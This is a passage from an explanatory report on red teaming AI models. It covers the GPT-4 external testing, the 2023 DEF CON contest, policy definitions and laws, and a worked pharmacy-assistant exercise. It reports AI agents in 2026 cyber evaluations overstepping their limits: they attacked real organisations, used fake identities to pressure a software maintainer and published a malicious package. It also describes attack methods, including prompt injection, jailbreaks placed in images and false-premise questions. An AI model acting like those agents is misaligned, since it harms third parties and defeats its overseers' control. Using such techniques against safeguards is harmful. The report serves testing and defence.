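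The experts found serious problems. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got the model to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, was surprised by how detailed the model's advice was on attacking military computer systems. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

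OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers to its monitoring. Kahn and other security testers saw the replies become considerably safer over the months. Maarten Sap, a specialist in toxic language, tried hard but could not get the model to recommend conversion therapy to him. But Pakzad still found stereotypes in the later versions. Murgia wrote that White's discovery allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear after release. "Ensure" seems too strong, because OpenAI called its safeguards "brittle in some cases" and acknowledged that "many risks still remain".

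The company also acknowledged that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of choosing them favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI firms. Boru Gollo, the Kenyan lawyer, was the only African tester. Pakzad's discovery about Farsi depended on OpenAI having recruited someone who could write it, and similar faults may have existed in languages that nobody on the team knew.

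Several testers were more worried about companies connecting the model to outside services. OpenAI soon did this through ChatGPT plug-ins, which could book and order things for users. The company said it had tested the plug-ins before launch. But the testers' months of work on a model that mainly wrote text could have shown little about a system that could spend a customer's money. Heather Frase, who had tested GPT-4's ability to help criminals, told Murgia that testing must continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

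### The public contest at DEF CON

The largest public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, the group that runs the conference's AI events, says that planning began in 2022 with interest from a few developers. After ChatGPT came out that November, people posted so many of its embarrassing replies that the developers' lawyers and communications staff wanted no part in an event for hackers. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel, though the event eventually went ahead.

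A trial with community-college students and support from the White House science office revived the plan. During the negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which company made each model and to wait six months before disclosing the findings. They had already dropped image generators from the contest because disturbing pictures affect people more than disturbing text.

Models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI took part, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The 2,244 participants included 220 students the organisers had flown in from 18 states. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. In one, contestants tried to get the model to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. In another, they tried to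 persuade a model playing a company's systems administrator to grant an employee full privileges. Other tasks were to make the model get a sum wrong, invent an American law or defend child labour. Contestants who believed they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading, and the three with the most points won graphics cards worth $4,500 each.

The organisers had learned from a rehearsal at Howard University that one grader could sort the submissions but lacked the cultural knowledge that some of them required. They therefore wanted more than one person to decide the final grades.

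*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, reports 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, 2,702 of which were accepted. It also gives an acceptance rate of 45.39%, although 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42%. If every conversation counts as an attempt, the rate is 15%. The table takes its count of conversations from the slides and its results from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024).

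| Task | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Grant an employee administrator privileges | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
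| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

People submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won, so the percentages that the Washington Post called success rates show how often the graders agreed with them, not how often attacks worked. If 100 people attempted a task, 98 gave up and the other two submitted successful conversations, the acceptance rate would be 100% even though almost nobody could do the task. The low figure for human rights violations could mean that the models resisted well, or that contestants and graders disagreed about what counts as excusing a violation.

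Contestants wanted points and could not do all 21 tasks properly in 50 minutes. They held twelve times as many conversations about the credit card as about inconsistent treatment of groups, so the contest tested the second problem much less thoroughly.

The most useful finding was that asking questions that contained a false assumption worked much better than telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick that failed in all 580 attempts. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Ordinary users often make this kind of mistake without meaning to attack anything. The organisers concluded that people who share their opinions and personal details with a chatbot may accidentally steer it towards telling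 them what they want to hear.

Reports differ on how well role play worked. The Washington Post reported that the chatbots largely resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. However, a summary of the organisers' report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), listed role play among the successful strategies. Both could be true if developers had trained their models to refuse the well-known scripts but not role play in general.

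That report appeared in April 2024, with authors from the organising groups and from Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models had taken part. Its data did not identify which company's model had produced each reply, because the companies had agreed to take part on the strength of that anonymity. The targets also differed, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection, so an average across them describes none of them well. A customer choosing between the eight companies could learn almost nothing from the report.

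In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), written for the White House science office, Mislove called the event the first public assessment of its kind. Sven Cattell, one of its organisers, called the Generative Red Team "misnamed" in a 2024 talk summarised by tl;dr sec. He argued that tests for bias or offensive language are not really red teaming, because there is no adversary. He was right by the security profession's definition, since the contestants had permission to attack but most of the tasks did not require them to imitate an adversary.

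The organisers changed the task for the next conference. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an openly available language model, against documentation written for the event. They had to show that the model behaved in ways its stated purpose and scope did not allow. They prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found this event less flashy and more procedural than the first, and less focused on single prompts that produced a bad reply.

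This was closer to what the 2020 report had proposed, because outsiders were trying to falsify a written statement about a system. The statement also gave the judges something definite to compare replies with. However, the organisers had deliberately made the documentation's claims too ambitious for any model to meet, so the contest showed that the procedure could work but not how trustworthy a developer's real documentation would be. Public exercises have since spread beyond the United States and the English language. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, describes a 2026 challenge, the second of its kind, that tested models in several Asia-Pacific languages and cultures.

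### The definition in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, less than three months after the first contest, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. The order mentions red teaming eight times and defines it largely in the words of the 2020 report.

| Element | 2020 report | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "a structured effort" | "a structured testing effort" |
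| Purpose | "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" |
| Target | "a plan, organization, or technical system" | "an AI system" |
| Setting | None given | "often in a controlled environment" |
| Developer's part | None given | "in collaboration with developers of AI" |
| Who does it | "often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" | "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" |
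| Approach | "an attacker's mindset and methods" | "adversarial methods" |
| Examples of flaws | None given | "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse |

The order kept the purpose and the dedicated teams. The word "testing" made the definition a little narrower, since a red team can also find flaws by reading documents, as Weissman's testers mostly did. The change of target narrowed it much more, because the 2020 wording let a red team examine the pharmacy's staff and launch plans as well as its assistant, while the order's wording covered only the assistant.

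"Often" applies to both the controlled environment and the collaboration, so the order required neither. Both phrases fit the GPT-4 exercise and the DEF CON contest, where the developers supplied the models and agreed to the terms. They fit Mindgard's uninvited attack on Doctronic's chatbot less well. Collaboration makes it easier to give a team proper access and fix the flaws it finds, but it also raises the Defense Science Board's concern about teams that are too close to their sponsors.

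The order also dropped the reference to an attacker's mindset. A tester can use an adversarial method, such as a misleading question, without imagining any particular enemy. Together with the new examples of flaws, this change widened the definition to include failures that no attacker causes and made discrimination, which the 2020 report had left aside, an explicit subject for red teams.

Definitions of red teaming came to match what developers were already doing. In March 2023 OpenAI had quoted the 2020 definition to describe its work on GPT-4, but admitted in a footnote that much of this work was really stress testing and that it was looking for clearer terms to avoid "false assurances". OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* later gave the company's own definition, which does not mention attackers and describes red teaming as a structured process of probing for "harmful capabilities,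 outputs, or infrastructural threats".

The order instructed NIST to develop guidelines for red teaming and required companies building the most advanced models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Researchers still cite the order's definition of red teaming, but that definition no longer has legal force.

### The charge of security theatre

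While the order was in force, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". The order's definition left open which risks a team should look for, who should take part, what resources they need and what should happen to the results. To look for answers, the researchers classified 104 research papers and studied six exercises: the DEF CON contest and tests of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

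The researchers found little consistency across the six exercises. Some teams were specialists who worked for months, some were crowdworkers or conference visitors with 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some were language models. People with little time focused on subjects where attacks succeeded easily, so harder subjects could go untested. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises, and complete costs for none. All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. The researchers noted that employees may hesitate to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who recommend it usually lack the power to stop it.

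Repairs were also hard to trace because developers often did not explain what they had changed. Their responses to outside researchers were mixed. In one case, researchers found that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI altered ChatGPT only after they published. Feffer and colleagues feared that companies could cite red teaming as a stamp of approval without disclosing what the team found or what happened next. They therefore wrote of "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

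The evidence supports a narrower criticism than that phrase suggests. The researchers conceded that companies do not publish everything they do, so the survey shows that outsiders could not tell whether red teaming had worked, not that it had failed. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Outside testers of DALL-E 2, which the survey did not cover, changed both a safeguard and the terms of release. The criticism is strongest against companies and governments that answer every question about safety by pointing to a red team.

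The survey's argument about research priorities is less convincing. The researchers divided the 104 papers by whether people would disagree about the harm. They found that 69 concerned disputed harms, such as hate speech, and only 19 concerned harms that everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private information. They concluded that the field was putting too much effort into disputed harms. But they counted instructions for building a bomb as a disputed harm, because some people would accept such a reply in some contexts. Many developers would make preventing such replies a top priority, and moving these cases to the other group would weaken the conclusion.

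They proposed a list of questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they wanted reports to cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer fixed and what other tests it ran. The GPT-4 report was uneven by this standard. OpenAI was unusually frank about who the testers were and what they might have missed, but it did not publish a list of the flaws they found with the status of each fix.

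### Whose interests a red team serves

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, by researchers at Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, makes a different criticism of the practice. The researchers interviewed 26 people and attended three public events, including the one at DEF CON. They concluded that in most exercises, organisers gather people who can think critically, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour and use the evidence to improve the system or test later ones. Such exercises do not examine the organisation that built the system or the society it affects. Military and security red teams often examine both, because accidents tend to have human as well as technical causes.

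In effect, the researchers wanted to restore the "plan" and "organization" that the executive order had removed from the definition. Their other main complaint was that the public can test only systems that companies have already built. A contestant at DEF CON could show that a model gave bad legal advice but had no say in whether anyone should sell a chatbot that gives legal advice.

The researchers did see some educational value in public events, and one organiser told them that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". Those people will not always agree. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, apparently because Google had tried to correct a bias by adding terms for diversity to users' requests. Some critics objected to the historical error and others to any attempt to correct the bias. A red team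 can discover that a model draws such pictures, but deciding what it should draw instead is a political question. The critique is persuasive about who gets to take part in that decision, but less clear about how a company should act when the public is divided.

### The case for a broad and flexible practice

Most of these critics want clearer definitions and firmer rules. The best argument against defining the method too strictly is that red teams are most valuable when nobody yet knows what to test. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. No benchmark for this existed because no one had thought of it, and a rule that limited red teaming to deliberate attacks would have excluded it. Once testers have found such a fault, engineers can write an automatic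 test and run it on every later version.

Faults can be serious even when no one is attacking the model. During preparations for DEF CON, someone told an open-source model the ages of their three children, and it responded with a detailed story about a kidnapping. For this reason, OpenAI argued that red teaming should not consider attacks or outputs in isolation. Different subjects also require different people and arrangements. A chemist may need weeks and a model without safeguards, while someone checking for stereotypes in Farsi needs the version that Iranians will use. A standard written for one would suit the other badly and might be out of date by the next generation of models.

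This is a good argument for letting teams work flexibly, but it does not justify letting companies choose what to report. Ahmad and colleagues say that developers "might choose to disclose" which versions they tested, when, and with what kinds of people. A company could let its testers explore whatever seemed promising and still be required to publish those facts, along with the hours spent and the serious faults left unrepaired. Some details would have to stay secret because they would help attackers.

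### What developers must do as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making red teaming a legal duty. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of such testing, but the article itself does not use the term. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* describes the Act as mandating red teaming, which is slightly too strong, because a developer might satisfy the article with another adversarial method. The duty has applied since August 2025. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but the Act does not require developers to publish it.

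In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists red teaming as one of several suitable methods, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Under the code, companies should also bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs.

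American state laws focus on what companies disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not mention red teaming. It also covers a much narrower range of risks than the exercises described above, since a chatbot that invents laws or insults a minority would not normally pose a catastrophic risk.

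New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. These duties do not include red teaming. If a developer's framework promised red teaming, however, an Illinois auditor could examine the red team's records, much as the 2020 report proposed.

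At the federal level, developers have made only voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A safety team may do red teaming and an auditor may check it, but a company could meet the December deadline without red teaming any of its models.

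## How an exercise is run, as set down in 2025 and 2026

Current laws let developers decide how to run an exercise, and the fullest descriptions of how to do so come from two developers, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI recruits outsiders and organises their work. Both papers are companies' accounts of their own practice, so they are better evidence of what large developers do than of how well it works.

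Microsoft's team drew eight lessons:

1. Work out what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks.
2. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.
3. Red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, because it can uncover kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet.
4. Automation lets a team cover more ground.
5. People remain essential for their judgment, specialist knowledge and understanding of other cultures.
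6. Harms such as bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing an AI system.

The imaginary pharmacy and its assistant can show what this advice involves in practice.

### Purpose

An exercise needs a decision that its results could change. The target's owner makes that decision and usually sets the first priorities. At OpenAI, staff choose the initial areas to test because they know how they built the model and have seen its early results.

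The purpose of an exercise affects every later step. A team looking for unknown risks needs freedom to explore, while a team testing one safeguard should attack it repeatedly. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues counted both as red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) used the term more narrowly, for detailed attacks on safeguards, and distinguished these from "expert probing", in which specialists try realistic tasks and rate how much the model would help a novice.

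The pharmacy's director must decide whether the assistant may send reorders to the warehouse without a pharmacist approving each one. She writes down in advance that any repeatable way to obtain a wrong dose or another patient's medicine will delay the change. If she set this threshold after seeing the results, she might tolerate the flaws because a contract was signed and a launch date set. Ahmad and colleagues think red teaming needs thresholds from outside the company, and a pharmacy regulator could supply them here.

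### Threat model

Microsoft's team describes an attack in five parts. The system is the model or product under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are the actor's methods, which the team records along with the steps to repeat them. The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who emails the user a prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their instructions from the text they process. The assistant then shows the user a malicious link, and the impact depends on what the link does, which could be to install malware.

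Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it and working backwards. A team that starts with a favourite attack may prove that it works without learning whether it could hurt anyone. The researchers also suggest skipping attacks that require capabilities the system lacks. For example, some attackers disguise a request in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, so trying this attack would probably waste time.

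Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. Their sample questions for medicine include whether a model is overconfident and whether it invents references. For tools, they ask where an ability such as making purchases adds risks beyond those of the model alone. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends detailed scenarios that cover the attacker, the methods, the stages of the attack and the likely impact.

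The pharmacy's staff and the red team write the threat model together. They start with two attackers.

| | Prying relative | Patient who wants more tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn what a family member is taking | Obtain twice the prescribed dose of a sleeping medicine |
| Access | Knows the patient's name, address and date of birth | Has a genuine account and a valid prescription |
| Skill | No technical knowledge | Persistent, and has read about jailbreaks online |
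| Suspected weakness | The identity check uses facts that a relative would know | The assistant believes claims about what a doctor said |
| Possible harm | Loss of privacy, and perhaps danger at home | Overdose or dependence |

Microsoft's scheme also allows for actors who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does. The pharmacy therefore adds a tired carer who confuses two patients' tablets. Such people are easy to leave out, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded from their interviews that practitioners thinking about risk tended to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular users involved.

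### Choice of team

The organiser picks the team, and the threat model should guide the choice. OpenAI had needed scientists and security specialists for GPT-4, but for DALL-E 3, an image generator, it cared more about experience of misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' languages, location, age, gender and education.

Employees can start early and see company secrets. Outsiders, who are more independent, can then use the employees' first findings to decide where to look. Microsoft's team has its own experts but has still needed specialists to judge output on subjects it could not assess. AI judges did well at simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, computer security and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging output to get harder as models improve, because testers will need to know more to recognise a dangerous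 answer.

Outside testers have interests too. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Payment could also influence them. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors but never makes payment depend on their results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but testers who hope to be invited back still have a reason to do so.

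Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this kind of red teaming on a large scale. The pharmacy hires four people who did not help build the assistant for three weeks of work: a hospital pharmacist, a security tester, a former help-desk worker and a Polish speaker, because many of its customers write in Polish.

### Access to the target

The developer decides which version the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

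| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model may be capable of, early enough to plan protections | It does not show how safe the product will be, and may be hard to use |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether protections inside the model, such as trained refusals, hold | The finished product will behave differently |
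| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | How some of the outer protections perform | Monitoring and enforcement may still be missing |
| After release | How the whole system performs in normal use | Customers are already using it |

How testers access the model also matters. An API lets them send many inputs automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what customers will see. OpenAI has also used platforms that display several replies side by side, which makes the replies easier to compare but steers testers towards set tasks.

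Testers also need access to the ordinary software around a model, as one of Microsoft's case studies shows. In a service that used AI to process videos, testers found a flaw that no test of the AI model would have revealed. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could have made the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach.

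The pharmacy gives its testers the complete assistant, connected to a copy of the ordering software with invented patients. They can also read the log of every order the assistant sends. For two days they get the model without the pharmacy's filters, so they can tell whether the model or the filters are stopping an attack.

### Instructions and rules of engagement

Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving testers a description of the product and its safeguards, a guide to the interface, the risks to focus on and a format for recording results. Testers looking for new risks get more freedom than those checking known ones. The wording of the instructions can affect what testers find.

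Human testers apply common sense to the rules of engagement. Someone hired to attack a practice network knows without being told that they should not deceive strangers. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that organisers cannot assume AI agents know this.

#### The incidents of summer 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published *Incident Report* in 2026. It had told agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of hidden data. The exercise tested the models' abilities rather than a product's safeguards, but a red team that uses agents as attackers faces the same danger.

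In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions were not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

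The behaviour began on July 25, and nobody was monitoring the agents live. AISI staff noticed strange network traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused harm, but wrote that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the internet. The instructions therefore needed to cover internet use as well as targets.

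A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the runs by reviewing 141,006 of them, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models were attempting exercises from an outside partner, Irregular. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

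In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

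Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. That would be worth doing, but AISI's experience suggests it would not be enough, because some of its agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. Technical barriers are safer because they do not depend on the agent interpreting its instructions correctly. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the permitted scope. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems that August. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology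 officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also called for real-time oversight.

#### The pharmacy's rules

The pharmacy's team plans to use an AI agent for some of its attacks, so the rules cover software as well as people. Testers may attack only the copy of the system. They may not contact real patients or doctors or post anything on public websites. The computer that runs the agent can connect only to the copy, and someone has checked that the invented clinics do not share names with real ones. One person watches the agent whenever it runs and can switch it off. Anyone who finds a real patient's data must stop and telephone a named manager. Because the pharmacy does not own the underlying model, the company that supplies it must also agree to the rules.

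### Attack sessions

During the sessions, the testers choose what to try next, within the rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise them to start with simple methods, because real attackers do. Academic researchers have developed attacks that calculate how to change an input, but these usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not allow.

One of Microsoft's case studies involved a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when testers placed the same kind of request as text on top of a picture. The developers had apparently done more to protect the text input than the image input.

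More serious attacks often combine several simple steps. In another Microsoft operation, testers extracted private data through steps that would not have done much damage alone. They wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions, used a prompt injection to make the system write a program that called those functions, and then ran the program.

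Because a model's answers vary, testers also need to repeat their attacks. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote descriptions of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex. They ran each description 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A single picture of a female secretary would have been almost no evidence of bias. Microsoft's team also built PyRIT, a free software tool that helps with this repetition.

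At the pharmacy, the tester playing the prying relative fails to get any information in the first week, because the assistant sends a code to the patient's telephone before discussing any medicine. The tester playing the patient asks directly for a double dose, and the assistant refuses. Over several messages, the tester then mentions that the doctor has already raised the dose, and asks for the order to match. The assistant politely replies that it cannot change a prescription, so anyone who read only the conversation would record a successful refusal. But the log shows that the assistant has sent the warehouse an order for twice the dose.

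### The welfare of testers

Testers may spend days trying to provoke hateful or violent material, and then have to read it closely enough to judge it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need a way to disengage.

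Distress can also come from conversations where nobody is hostile. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a loved one or who talked about harming themselves, to see how chatbots responded. The team was developing guidelines for this with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

The organiser is responsible for these protections, which can fail if testers lose money by using them. A freelancer paid by the hour, for example, may not feel free to stop. The pharmacy needs someone to play a customer in despair who asks about sleeping tablets. It describes the work beforehand, lets testers decline without giving a reason, limits each session to an hour and pays them for the full day. It also plans fewer of these conversations than the director first wanted, because they were adding little after the first few dozen.

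### Recording and scoring a finding

OpenAI asks testers to record the complete exchange, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues expect records to become more elaborate as systems use more tools. The pharmacy's finding, for example, depends on an order log. The team writes up the finding using Microsoft's scheme, with a row for the result.

| Part | The double-dose finding |
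|---|---|
| System | The complete assistant, connected to a copy of the ordering software |
| Actor | A patient with a valid prescription who wants more tablets |
| Technique | False claims about a doctor's decision, spread over several messages |
| Result | A wrong order in 6 of 20 attempts, although the assistant refused in writing every time |
| Weakness | The ordering software accepts any dose the assistant sends |
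| Impact | The patient receives twice the prescribed dose |

The pharmacy then asks a senior pharmacist who is neither a tester nor an engineer to decide how serious the finding is, because testers may be tempted to exaggerate what they found, and engineers to play down what they would have to fix.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a scoring method used at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. Graders score the request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply can make the request look innocent and a dangerous one can make it look malicious. To score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, they then ask what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code only has to find a target.

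The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. If a model writes a working tool that scans for security holes, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named somebody else's system. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, because attackers often split a task into pieces that look harmless. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

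Scale AI sells this work to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits if customers believe that scoring takes specialists. Its argument for scoring the request first is still sensible, but before paying for the method, a customer should ask whether graders who use it agree with each other more often.

Scale AI's method also fits the pharmacy's finding imperfectly, because it was built around misuse, where the user's aim matters a great deal. Without the reply, the patient's messages look like an honest request from someone whose dose has changed, which would reduce the severity. But the extra tablets are just as dangerous to a patient who has misunderstood the doctor as to one who is lying. Bullwinkel and colleagues' view that harm to an innocent user is probably worse is more useful here. For a fault that can injure the user, the pharmacy should give more weight to the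 injury.

Developers have not agreed on a common scale, as Anthropic noted in 2026 when it published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Each jailbreak is scored on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. This rule helps keep a company from playing down its own problems, although the company still assigns the initial scores.

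The senior pharmacist rates the double dose as critical. The attack needs no technical skill, a confused patient could cause the same error by accident, and nobody would check the order before it left the warehouse. The double dose also meets the threshold the director set at the start, so the assistant cannot yet send orders unchecked.

### Repair

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This makes sense because a product's engineers know it best, but it also means the red team cannot ensure that a risk gets fixed. The video service's engineers replaced the outdated program and isolated it from the network, so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage.

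Some findings need a policy decision before anyone can fix them. After an exercise, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing rule covers the behaviour. If none does, they must decide whether to write one or change what they want the model to do. Outside testers may disagree with the company, which has the final say. Tech Policy Press, writing about a public red-teaming challenge run by OpenAI, asked who decides which risks are worth addressing. Outsiders can have a larger role in repairs. For example, OpenAI worked with CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

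The pharmacy's engineers first propose telling the assistant to be more suspicious of claims about doctors. The security tester objects that the ordering software would still accept any dose. They agree to have the software compare orders with the prescription and reject any that don't match, so that someone who fools the assistant still can't change the dose.

### Retest

Microsoft's team used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls a break-fix cycle, to make the Phi-3 models safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders may achieve more by working together continuously than in a single round. Like Hebbard's students, they want to make an attack require more resources than it is worth.

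The pharmacy's team repeats the original attack 20 times on the repaired system, and no wrong order gets through. In keeping with Weissman's approach, the team then tries variations and finds that a patient can persuade the assistant to place next month's order early. Each order shows the correct dose, so the software accepts both, and the patient gets twice the tablets. The engineers add a check on dates.

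The team also sends 200 valid reorders to check that the repairs have not harmed ordinary customers. The software rejects nine, in each case because the doctor had written the dose per day and the assistant had sent it per tablet. The engineers correct this, and the team reruns the attacks and the reorders. This time all the attacks fail and all 200 reorders go through. The director allows the assistant to send orders without a pharmacist's approval for medicines where a doubled dose would do little harm, and keeps the approval requirement for the rest.

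Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned findings into repeatable tests for DALL-E 3, which receives its requests through a language model. Testers' prompts had exposed gaps in the protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like them. An automatic classifier then checked whether the language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably before passing it to DALL-E 3.

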